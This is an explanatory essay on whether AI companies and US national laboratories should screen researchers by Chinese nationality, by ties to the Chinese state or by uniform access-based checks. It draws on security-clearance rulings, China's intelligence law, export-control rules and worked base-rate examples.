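# Screening researchers for foreign-government ties: state affiliation or nationality?

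## Citizenship, descent and ties to a state: what vetting can check

An AI company has to decide which of its people may work near its unreleased models and its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Vetting, or screening, means the checks an employer or a government runs before it gives someone such access, and sometimes for as long as the person keeps it. National laboratories and defence contractors have vetted staff for decades, while AI companies started more recently. In the United States, the debate over how AI companies should vet people is mostly about China.

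The fear is of an insider, someone with authorised access who takes or passes on protected information. Rivals can already get a lot without one. In September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) said that China-based companies were distilling American models, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Distillation means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them. This produces only an imitation, and only of a model that outsiders can query. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says that an insider could take the weights themselves or source code, or could query an internal model that is typically more capable and less constrained than the public one.

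The companies have responded by hiring more counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites workforce data showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025, and that OpenAI hired 22, compared with nine. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors, in the filing before its stock-market listing that month, that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that state-backed actors might pressure staff after they join. An identity check can catch an applicant using a false identity, but no check at hiring can catch an employee whom a foreign service first approaches two years later, which is one reason vetting extends into monitoring.

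### The facts a screen can use

A Chinese national is a citizen of the People's Republic of China, wherever they live and whatever visa or residence permit they hold. A person of Chinese descent has Chinese ancestry and may be a citizen of any country, including the United States. A state affiliation is a tie to a government or to its ruling party, military or intelligence services, such as a job, funding, a contract or an award from a talent programme. Talent programmes are government schemes that pay researchers abroad to bring their knowledge or work to the sponsoring country.

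A hypothetical engineer was born in Wuhan, studied at a public university there, came to the United States for her doctorate and became an American citizen. Her parents still live in Wuhan. She has worked only for American companies and has never taken Chinese research money. Whether a screen flags her depends on which of these facts it uses.

| Fact | The engineer | Does the screen flag her? |
|---|---|---|
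| Citizenship | American | No |
| Country of birth | China | Yes |
| Permanent residence | Held a green card until she naturalised | No |
| Descent | Chinese | Yes |
| Family abroad | Parents in Wuhan | Yes |
| Past employer or university | American employers, Chinese public university | Depends on which universities worry the screener |
| Funding | None from China | No |
| Talent-programme membership | None | No |
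| Conduct at work | Nothing out of order | No |

Under Article 9 of China's Nationality Law, a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another citizenship automatically loses the Chinese one. In *ISCR Case No. 15-06650*, a ruling on a China-born engineer's security clearance, Matchinski (2017) accepted that naturalisation had ended the woman's Chinese citizenship. A rule about Chinese nationals therefore stops applying to an engineer from Wuhan on the day she takes the oath, although anyone who could pressure her parents still can. The same rule still bars a colleague who came to California at the age of four, holds a green card and has no relatives left in China, because he is still a Chinese national.

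Descent is the least reliable guide to a researcher's government ties, since it includes people whose families left China a century ago. No side in this dispute proposes screening by descent, but the worry is that hurried reviewers will do it anyway by assuming ties from a surname.

Ties to a state are closer to what a security officer wants to know, and anyone can have them, including a professor born in Minnesota who holds a Chinese talent-programme award. But they are harder to establish than citizenship. A passport usually settles citizenship quickly, whereas finding out who funded someone's laboratory ten years ago takes work and often depends on what the person chooses to disclose. The Pentagon has this problem with the professors it funds. Sternstein's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon turned to AI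 to vet them after a watchdog criticised its understaffing. It also reports experts' warning that software that misclassifies a research partnership could mask real espionage unless a human makes the final judgement.

### What the screen decides

A government can refuse someone a visa. An employer can reject them, investigate them further before deciding, hire them with limited access, or hire them and monitor what they do. Much of the dispute arises because people confuse these decisions. They take a call for closer investigation of Chinese ties as a call for a hiring ban, or an objection to a ban as an objection to investigation.

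How much a fact about someone should count can depend on the decision being made. Having parents in Wuhan seems a weak reason to refuse the engineer a job, but it is a more ordinary reason for a security officer to talk with her at length before she gets the ability to copy weights. In April 2026, two senators asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employ and how many of them could reach the weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*. The two numbers might be very different.

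In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied a nationality criterion to access alone, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, inside the United States or out. (US law treats some releases of technology to a foreigner on American soil as exports.) The order covered Canadians on work visas but not American citizens born in Wuhan. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Just Security adds that Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

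Just Security proposes matching the level of scrutiny to what a job gives access to. Most employees would have their immigration status checked and be screened against government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face vetting close to what the government requires for access to classified information.

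Whatever the decision, a screen can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an innocent person whom the screen flags or excludes, and a miss is an insider whom it lets through. A stricter screen of the same kind usually has fewer misses and more false positives. How many more depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of a group who are insiders before anyone screens them. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is an insider. A screen that is certain to catch the insider but wrongly flags one in twenty innocent people will flag about 250 of them. (These figures are invented; nobody knows the real base rate at an AI company.) An extra interview would be a nuisance for those 250 people, but losing their jobs would be much more serious, so the decision matters as much as the criterion.

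Companies also have difficulty learning from their vetting decisions. A company that turns an applicant away almost never finds out whether it was right, because the applicant never gets access to anything worth stealing. It learns that it wrongly cleared someone when that person is caught, but wrongful rejections mostly go unnoticed except by the people rejected.

### How a security clearance weighs foreign ties

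The US government has a detailed procedure for vetting someone like the engineer. A security clearance is permission to see classified information, and with narrow exceptions only American citizens can get one. Once applicants meet this nationality requirement, the questions are about their ties. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD-4, set out the criteria and bind every executive agency that decides on clearances. The Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, uses them for access to classified matter and special nuclear material.

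Two of SEAD-4's thirteen guidelines deal with foreign countries. Guideline B, on foreign influence, concerns contacts and interests abroad that could divide an applicant's allegiance or expose them to pressure. Contact with a relative in another country counts against an applicant if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or coercion. Substantial business interests abroad and failure to report a foreign association also count against them. The adjudicator then looks for mitigating facts, such as that the contact is casual and rare, that the relative's position makes it unlikely the applicant would have to choose between the relative's interests and those of the United States, or that the applicant has such deep roots in the United States that they would settle any conflict in its favour. Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers acts such as taking a post with a foreign government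 or hiding a foreign passport, but a second citizenship does not disqualify an applicant by itself.

The adjudicator must weigh all this together, good and bad, under what SEAD-4 calls the whole-person concept, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. SEAD-4 rules out discrimination by national origin, but it also has adjudicators consider which country a contact lives in and whether that country is known to target Americans for secrets. Adjudicators therefore consider where an applicant's parents live but not where the applicant was born, though for first-generation immigrants these tend to be the same country.

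Contested cases involving contractors' staff go to administrative judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, whose decisions are published. One from July 2026 closely resembles the case of the invented engineer. Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, considered a mechanical engineer who came from China as a student in 2006, took an American doctorate and naturalised in 2022. His mother had been a front-desk clerk at a local hospital, and his father, a former clerk at a government agency, had retired after a disability. The engineer spoke to them once or twice a week, about health and food. His supervisor called him one of the firm's top employees. Harvey did not doubt the man's loyalty but refused the clearance because Chinese officials could use his parents, however obscure, to coerce him. Applicants with family in a hostile country carry a "very heavy burden" of showing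 otherwise.

The engineer's parents-in-law were also Chinese citizens, but Harvey discounted those ties because they had green cards and lived in the family's American home. Harvey considered whether relatives lived within reach of the Chinese authorities and did not count citizenship alone.

A relative's ties to the state did not consistently decide the outcome either. Coacher (2022), in *ISCR Case No. 19-03497*, refused an engineer whose mother had spent 25 years as a doctor for the Chinese army, but Harvey reached the same result in the case involving a hospital clerk. Matchinski granted a clearance to a woman whose parents-in-law had both worked for a branch of the Chinese military. Her own parents were dead, and she was not close to her husband's. In these three decisions, closeness to the relative seems to matter more than the relative's employer. However, this evidence comes from only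 three judges, and Matchinski was applying an older version of the guidelines, before the appeal board faulted a judge in 2019 for underestimating the threat from China.

The process also examines people whom a rule about Chinese nationals would not cover. Hale (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, cleared a professor born in Spain who had founded two companies with former students, both Chinese nationals by his account, and had advised bodies backed by the Spanish government. Cefola (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00460*, denied clearance to a consultant born in Taiwan, whose father had retired from Taiwan's air force and who listed 55 other contacts with Taiwanese citizenship. Cefola considered those ties in light of Chinese pressure on Taiwan, and the consultant had offered no evidence to explain them. But Taiwanese origin alone did not lead to refusal. Foreman (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 23-02826*,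 cleared a Taiwan-born linguist who was supporting her destitute father there.

Foreman also quotes the Supreme Court's instruction that clearance decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials." The government openly accepts false positives to have fewer misses. In return, the applicant gets a fair amount of procedural protection. Harvey's engineer received written reasons, had a lawyer, called witnesses and got an 18-page decision, though the process took from December 2024 to July 2026.

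Private hiring has no equivalent. A company cannot see the government's counterintelligence files, and a rejected candidate may never learn that foreign ties played a part. When a California employer pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate, state law requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and to let the candidate request the report. Just Security notes that these requirements are hard to reconcile with a counterintelligence assessment. Under a June 2026 presidential memorandum, federal agencies may offer AI companies help with personnel vetting.

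Just Security suggests that labs adapt SEAD-4 for their most sensitive jobs. The directive's questions would suit labs, but its standard of proof might not. If a lab applied that standard as Harvey did, it would probably keep the engineer from Wuhan away from the weights, and she would have no judge to hear her side.

The dispute over what AI companies should do has three main positions. Supporters of a nationality rule would bar or restrict people because of their citizenship, which in this dispute means keeping Chinese nationals away from the most sensitive work. Supporters of an affiliation rule would bar or restrict people affiliated with a state, whatever their citizenship. Supporters of uniform checks would base vetting, access limits and monitoring on what a person can reach, regardless of their country.

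## The case for restricting Chinese nationals

The widest nationality rule under discussion comes from eleven Republican US senators. In January 2026 they asked the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to stop the 17 national laboratories from giving any Chinese national access to their sites, information or technology (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). The senators wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to use the laboratories' expertise in the AI race with China. About 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval for access in fiscal year 2024, not counting permanent residents, who the senators think may number in the hundreds or thousands. The Washington Times (2026) interpreted the request as covering resident aliens too.

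Cotton and another signatory, Mike Lee, wrote to Wright again in June because they thought his department had not substantially reduced the numbers. Their letter (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) gives the department's figures for fiscal 2025: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 formal employees. It is unclear how much these groups overlap, or whether the employees include permanent residents.

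When Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks questioned nine AI companies in April, they also asked which jobs, if any, each company considers too sensitive for a Chinese national to hold. Their letter, in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), does not call for a ban. But a company that answered that any job with access to model weights is too sensitive would have a nationality rule, though a much narrower one than Cotton wants for the laboratories.

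The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers that the department's concerns included Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). The website AIChief describes the complaint as being about foreign nationals, which is a different group. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, replied that the company's personnel go through government clearance vetting. But clearances go almost entirely to American citizens, so his reply can't cover the company's Chinese nationals.

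A federal judge found the Pentagon's action unlawful in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the passage of an earlier memo in which Michael explained why the risk had become unacceptable. He blamed Anthropic's contract terms, its dealings with the press and its questions about a military operation, and did not mention foreign staff. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. This makes the staffing concern look like an afterthought. However, the judge ruled on retaliation, due process and misuse of a procurement law, so the decision does little to settle whether employing Chinese nationals is dangerous.

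Some people in the technology industry would go further than the senators. After the FBI arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI in October 2026, Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril and Shaun Maguire of the investment firm Sequoia Capital argued that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". Casiano (2026) reports in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* that advocacy groups later that month called foreign nationals at companies like OpenAI and Google a security threat. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that the arrested man had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade. A citizens-only rule would have kept OpenAI from hiring him, but a rule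 about Chinese nationals would not have.

### The argument

The case for restricting Chinese nationals is roughly as follows. Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, and if someone abroad refuses, the state can put pressure on relatives at home. Investigators cannot reliably find ties that the Chinese government wants to hide, and they have too many people to check. The theft of an AI model cannot be undone. An employer who cannot tell which Chinese nationals are dangerous is therefore safer keeping all of them away from the most sensitive work.

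This argument can hold even if few Chinese nationals are disloyal. The January letter sometimes claims more than the argument needs, as when it refers to Chinese nationals "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). Elsewhere the senators make the more defensible claim that the regime can compel scientists who do not work for it. Supporters can add that a bar protects Chinese researchers themselves, because nobody has a reason to threaten a researcher's parents if the researcher has nothing to hand over.

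### What Chinese law requires

Only the legal step depends directly on citizenship. Cotton and Lee told Wright in June that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask citizens for this help, and Article 10 allows the agencies to work abroad.

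The senators' reading is somewhat stronger than the text. No article expressly extends the duty to citizens living abroad or limits it to people in China. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests. Under Article 28, people who obstruct intelligence work face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime, but the law sets no separate penalty for declining a request.

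Lawyers have mostly argued about the reach of China's National Intelligence Law in connection with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that took a narrow view of what the state could demand of the company and its foreign subsidiaries. In 2019 the Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling read the law more broadly, as applying to Chinese citizens who live abroad. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, objected to the Zhong Lun opinion's whole approach. He argued that the limits written into the statute matter little because no Chinese court would enforce them against the party-state. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School titled his 2024 commentary *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*.

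Clarke's objection supports the senators' case in one respect. If the security services can ignore the law's limits, then "in accordance with law" gives a Chinese engineer in California very little protection. But they can then also ignore the fact that someone has given up Chinese citizenship. An American citizen with parents in Wuhan owes China no duty under Article 7, but an intelligence officer may visit her parents anyway. In practice, the risk depends on whether the services have leverage over a person, and the statute seems to add only a little to that leverage.

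### Pressure through relatives

There is good evidence that the Chinese state puts pressure on people abroad, often through their families:

- Freedom House, an American human rights organisation, counted 1,219 physical attacks, detentions and similar acts by governments against people abroad between 2014 and 2024. It attributed 272 of them, or 22%, to China, more than to any other country.
- The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 targets of Chinese pressure in 23 countries for an investigation it published in 2025. Half said that the authorities had intimidated or questioned their relatives at home.
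- Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from China and Hong Kong at universities in Europe and North America for a 2024 report. Almost a third said that officials had harassed their families.
- Safeguard Defenders, a group that studies Chinese policing, used official Chinese figures to estimate in 2022 that the government had brought back nearly 10,000 people since 2014. Pressing relatives was one of its usual methods.

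Most of these people were critics of the government, members of persecuted minorities or fugitives from Chinese police. The interviewees were not randomly sampled from Chinese people abroad, so the shares can't be used to estimate how many engineers face the same treatment. None of these figures measure how often intelligence officers have threatened someone's parents to get trade secrets. Such threats would presumably work for that too, but a threatened engineer might go to the FBI. An officer who offers money or a prestigious job in China runs less risk of being reported.

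On AI, Grassley and Banks relied on an April 2025 report. By their account, it found that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of national policy. It also documented intimidation of Chinese citizens and other ethnic Chinese people who work on frontier AI abroad, and described those with family or money in China as especially susceptible. The senators gave no figures for these claims.

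If the report is right, pressure from the Chinese government depends mainly on whether a researcher has family or assets in China, and citizenship is only a rough guide to who does. A naturalised engineer with family in Wuhan would then be more exposed than a colleague who is still a Chinese national but has no relatives left in China.

Even American citizenship does not protect people who travel to China. In 2018 the authorities stopped two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from leaving the country, apparently to lure back their father, a former bank executive wanted for fraud. The siblings did not get home until 2021.

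Citizenship makes some difference to how much pressure the Chinese government can put on a researcher. Chinese nationals abroad need a Chinese consulate to renew their passports, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project has documented consulates refusing to renew Uyghurs' passports. If the police detain a Chinese national on a visit home, American diplomats have no right to see them. Someone on a temporary visa may also have to move back to China in a few years, which gives them a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government. This applies much less to permanent residents, so it supports a rule about temporary visas better than a rule about nationality.

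A nationality rule also misses the roughly half of immigrants from China in the United States who have become citizens. In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign staff at AI companies. If the government adopted her proposal, the rule would miss more people.

Supporters of a nationality rule can reasonably accept that naturalised citizens face pressure too, and ask for individual checks on those who want the most sensitive jobs. The security clearance system already does this by requiring citizenship first and then examining foreign ties. On this view, the fact that the rule misses some naturalised citizens who pose a risk is no reason to admit Chinese nationals. But an employer who adopts the rule still has to investigate people's families, which is much of the work the rule was supposed to save.

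### Whether vetting could do the job instead

Besides the danger of coercion, the senators gave Wright two practical reasons for not relying on vetting. One was that the Chinese government hides its ties to researchers. Such ties are hard to prove, and a researcher without a formal tie could still help China, now or later. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports a US intelligence warning that China is mobilising private firms and ordinary citizens, as well as the government, to steal AI and chip technology.

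This is a good reason not to trust a clean background check, but a weaker reason to restrict people by citizenship, because naturalised Americans and people with no Chinese background can also hide ties. An employer concerned about hidden ties might put less effort into background checks and more into limiting what any one employee can copy.

The other reason the senators gave was that Chinese nationals were arriving faster than the Energy Department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence could vet them. In July, former officials complained more generally to the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

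One argument for a ban is that it would reduce the vetting office's workload. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) quotes a Senate committee's figures for fiscal 2023, when the laboratories gave access to about 40,000 foreign citizens, a little over 8,000 of them from China or Russia. Barring both groups would have cut the number of foreigners to check by about a fifth, and might have cut the work by more, since Chinese and Russian applicants presumably need longer investigations. The office would still have had some 32,000 people to check, and Congress could also deal with a shortage of investigators by paying for more of them.

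An AI company has far fewer people to check than the government does, and only some of them have access to the model weights. Workload is therefore a much weaker reason for a company to adopt a nationality rule, although a company also has less information to work with.

### The cost of one theft

Grassley and Banks compared stealing model weights to stealing a finished AI product rather than a blueprint. A thief who has the weights doesn't have to build the model and needs only suitable computers to run it, and the company cannot get the copy back. The loss shrinks as better models replace the stolen one, but by then the thief may have used it for months, including to develop a successor.

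When a loss is this large, even a small difference in risk can justify turning someone away. Let p be the chance that a Chinese candidate would become an insider, and q the same chance for whoever gets the job instead. L is the loss from a theft, and V is what the company gives up by hiring its second choice. Excluding the candidate pays if

(p − q) × L > V.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a theft would cost the company $10 billion and that the second-choice candidate is worth $1 million less to it than the Chinese candidate. Excluding the Chinese candidate then saves money on average if hiring them instead would raise the chance of a theft by more than one in 10,000. No company could measure a difference that small, so supporters of a nationality rule conclude that companies shouldn't take the chance.

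The same calculation would also exclude many other people, including naturalised citizens with parents in China and probably anyone with large debts or a grudge against their manager. It also leaves out other ways of lowering the risk. If two people have to approve every copy of the weights, p and q both fall, and the gap between them probably shrinks. The calculation therefore supports a nationality rule mainly for the few jobs in which one person could take the whole model and no such control is practical.

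It gives much less support to barring Chinese nationals from all 17 laboratories. Much of the research there is unclassified, and the scientists publish a good deal of it. Cotton and Lee know this, since they asked Wright whether he would cap Chinese participation in unclassified areas. They could answer that visitors to an open laboratory learn unpublished methods and get to know people who work on secret projects. That risk is real, but it is quite different from the theft of a finished model.

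The Washington Times cites as a precedent the Chinese espionage against American nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s. It says that, according to the CIA, China obtained secrets on every deployed American warhead. The damage assessment that the CIA released in 1999 was more guarded, finding that China had obtained at least basic design information on several modern American weapons. On either account, the episode shows that theft can do serious harm. It is less useful as evidence that a nationality rule prevents theft, because warhead designs were classified and the people with authorised access to them already needed clearances and, with few exceptions, American citizenship.

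### Nationality rules already in force

The existing rule closest to what Cotton wants covers the nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and the plants that produce nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of these sites. The energy secretary can waive the bar for individuals but must justify doing so to Congress. The January letter is aimed mainly at the other 14 laboratories, which have no such statutory bar.

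In September 2025, NASA cut off Chinese nationals' access to its buildings, materials and networks without a new law. A spokeswoman said the aim was to keep the agency's work secure. Bloomberg, which broke the story, described those affected as holding US visas. Many were contractors, students or university scientists who contributed to NASA research, and some found out when they could no longer log in.

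The Wolf Amendment is closer to an affiliation rule than to a ban on Chinese scientists, though people often cite it as another such ban. Congress first passed it in 2011 and has renewed it in annual spending laws since. It forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral work with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors. NASA can go ahead with an exchange if it consults the FBI and certifies to Congress 30 days beforehand that the exchange carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. In 2023 NASA used this exception to let researchers it funds apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back.

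In 2013 officials at NASA's Ames research centre in California misapplied the amendment and turned Chinese nationals away from a conference on the Kepler space telescope, citing the restrictions. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the amendment, wrote to NASA's administrator that it did not restrict individual Chinese nationals unless they were representing their government. NASA reversed the decision.

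Cotton and Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025 to cover the remaining laboratories. According to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026), Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking the bill in June 2026. Two months later the Free Beacon reported that Representative Pat Harrigan was leading a House version, which it predicted would win broad support from both parties. That version would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories and revoke existing access for visitors and assignees.

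The bill would let the energy secretary grant a waiver when the benefits of someone's access outweigh the national security and economic risks. The secretary would first have to consult the director of the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, which the senators think has more Chinese nationals to vet than it can handle. The department would have to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

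## The case for screening by ties to the Chinese state

Cotton and Lee want to restrict Chinese nationals because the Chinese government can make demands of them. Supporters of an affiliation rule worry about the same government but would screen for people it employs, pays or has under contract. Many Chinese nationals in American technology have no such tie, and a few Americans do.

Supporters of screening by ties argue that a tie to the Chinese state is evidence about an individual, which a citizenship shared by 1.4 billion people is not. A nationality rule treats a doctoral student whom the Chinese army sent abroad the same as a Uyghur programmer who fled Xinjiang to escape the party. An affiliation rule stops only the student. It also covers people whom a nationality rule misses, such as Charles Lieber, the American chemist at Harvard whom a jury convicted in 2021 of lying about his Chinese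 talent-programme contract.

People can also end their ties. A professor who has to choose between a Chinese appointment and an American job can resign from the appointment, and a rule that requires her to disclose such appointments gives her a reason to. If she hides the appointment instead, she has lied to her employer, which is much easier to prove than espionage and may be enough to dismiss her.

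The rule's main weakness is that it misses people who could be pressured through their families. Suppose the Uyghur programmer has a brother in a Xinjiang prison. The programmer has no tie to the Chinese state and probably hates it, but an intelligence officer could put strong pressure on him by offering to free the brother. A company can add questions about relatives, as the clearance system does, but nearly everyone who grew up in China has relatives there. The more weight the company gives to those relatives, the closer its results come to those of a rule based on Chinese origin. The senators' objection about hidden ties also applies to an affiliation rule.

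### How an affiliation screen works

Private employers have no standard procedure, but another invented candidate can show roughly how a thorough screen would work. He is a machine-learning researcher who studied at the Harbin Institute of Technology, earned a doctorate in Toronto on a Chinese state scholarship, then worked for two years at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and is now applying to an American AI company.

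The applicant first fills in a form listing every job, appointment, grant, scholarship and consulting contract of the past ten years, in any country, including unpaid and honorary posts, and any dealings with a talent programme. Everyone who applies for that kind of job should get the same form, because giving it only to applicants with Chinese names would be screening by descent. The company asks to see the contract for anything still running, because the title of a post reveals little about what its holder has promised to do.

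The company then compares the names on the form with government lists. In 2020, the Commerce Department put the Harbin institute on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Matching names is fiddly because a Chinese institution may have several English names, and a listed institute may be part of an unlisted university.

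A search of publications and patents helps show whether the form is complete. Scientific papers normally give the authors' employers and often their funders, and patents usually name an owner. For example, a paper from last year might list the candidate at a state laboratory in Harbin that he left off the form. Common names complicate the search, because a database may hold hundreds of authors called Wei Zhang.

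The candidate may have hidden a job, or his old supervisor may have added the laboratory to the paper to please a funder. The company has to interview him to find out, and can ask who paid him, whether he has emails about the paper, and what obligations he still has to anyone in China. A candidate with an innocent explanation can often document it, so rejecting people on the search results alone would be a mistake.

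The company's next step depends on the access the job gives. A researcher's unexplained link to a laboratory might not matter much for work on the billing system, but it would be a good reason to keep him away from model weights until he has explained it. The company also has to repeat the checks every year or two.

### Which ties count for most

The strength of a tie as evidence depends on how much more common it is among insiders than among innocent applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of insiders working for China and a quarter of innocent applicants from China have a degree from a listed university. Finding such a degree then only doubles the odds that an applicant is an insider. If the odds were 1 to 5,000 before, they are now 1 to 2,500.

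Now suppose that one insider in ten has a secret talent-programme contract, compared with one innocent applicant in 1,000. Finding a contract multiplies the odds that an applicant is an insider by 100, bringing them to 1 to 50. But nine insiders in ten have no such contract, so failing to find one lowers the odds by only about a tenth. A company should therefore take a strong tie very seriously but not treat the absence of one as clearance.

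Talent-programme contracts are strong evidence when the researcher has promised something that conflicts with the job. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 has a useful list of terms that make a programme "malign", including passing on intellectual property without permission, recruiting other researchers, keeping the arrangement secret and being unable to end it except in extraordinary circumstances. A disclosed contract to give lectures in Shanghai every summer is much weaker evidence. A current job at a military institute is strong evidence whether or not the researcher disclosed it, because the employer itself would want the technology.

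A degree from a listed university is weak evidence by itself. Harbin Institute of Technology is one of seven universities with close links to China's arms industry, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. But it also teaches large numbers of undergraduates, who mostly got in at about 18 through an exam. Doctoral research in one of its weapons laboratories would be much stronger evidence, so the screener needs to know what someone studied, with whom and who paid for it.

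State scholarships fall somewhere in between. The China Scholarship Council, the main government funder of study abroad, generally requires its scholars to return and work in China for two years or repay the money with a penalty. If a scholar does neither, guarantors in China, often relatives, are liable. Once a researcher has worked the two years or repaid the money, the scholarship is just part of their education. If the candidate from Toronto still owes the money, the Chinese government has some leverage over him and his guarantors, though he could end it by repaying.

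Membership of the Communist Party is weaker evidence than it sounds. The party has about 100 million members, many of whom joined as students or to get ahead at work. Holding a party office is a closer tie. Applicants also have a reason to lie about membership that has nothing to do with spying, because American immigration law denies permanent residence to many party members.

### A version for AI companies

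Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel's Just Security proposal for three tiers of vetting takes two of its tools from export control. One is the technology control plan, an employer's written procedures for who may access export-controlled information and on what conditions. Universities and defence contractors have used such plans for years. A plan typically identifies the technology, lists the people who may use it, and describes the locks, separate networks and training that keep it from everyone else.

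AI companies already have parts of such a plan in place. Constantin reports that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A full plan would also restrict access to computer systems, and could specify, for instance, which tier of vetting each kind of access requires.

The Commerce Department often requires a control plan when it licenses a company to share controlled technology with a foreign employee, but the plan does not necessarily replace the licence. If a technology requires a licence for China, the company needs one to share it with a Chinese national on a work visa, even if its vetting of that person finds nothing of concern.

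The other tool is the "substantive contacts" test in section 126.18 of the US arms-export regulations. This section deals with foreign companies, such as a British manufacturer that has permission to receive unclassified American defence technology and employs people from other countries. The manufacturer can share the technology with those employees without asking Washington about each of them. It must either rely on security clearances from its own government or screen its staff for substantive contacts with restricted countries, which include China, and have non-disclosure agreements in place. The current text, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, counts these as substantive contacts:

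- regular travel to the country;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- business relationships with people from there;
- keeping a home there;
- a salary or other continuing payment from there;
- continued demonstrated allegiance to the country;
- other acts that indicate a risk of diversion, meaning that the technology might go somewhere it shouldn't.

Nationality alone does not bar an employee. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from China, the manufacturer must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. The manufacturer must also keep its screening records for five years.

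This is a rather loose test of ties to a state. It would catch a salary from a Chinese ministry, as an affiliation screen should, but also a weekly call to a mother in Wuhan, which is continuing contact with a Chinese national. Although the test ignores the employee's own nationality, it counts that of their friends and family, so read literally it would flag most employees from China and many of their spouses.

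The vagueness has bothered companies from the start. When the State Department adopted the rule, it rejected a request to replace the concept of substantive contacts with a clearer definition of a foreign person, according to the Federal Register (2011). The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the office in charge, told companies that the standard was discretionary and that they could write in as a last resort if they were still unsure. The department later proposed deleting the statement that nationality does not in itself prohibit access. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, the department considered the statement redundant and did not intend to change its vetting policy. The statement was still in the regulations in June 2026.

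Section 126.18 applies only to foreign employers, but an American AI company could use it as a model. The company could improve on it by counting payments, positions and business interests as ties, while ordinary contact with relatives would lead to a conversation, and only for the most sensitive jobs.

### Government help with vetting

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, or until around October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as practice attacks and sharing threat intelligence.

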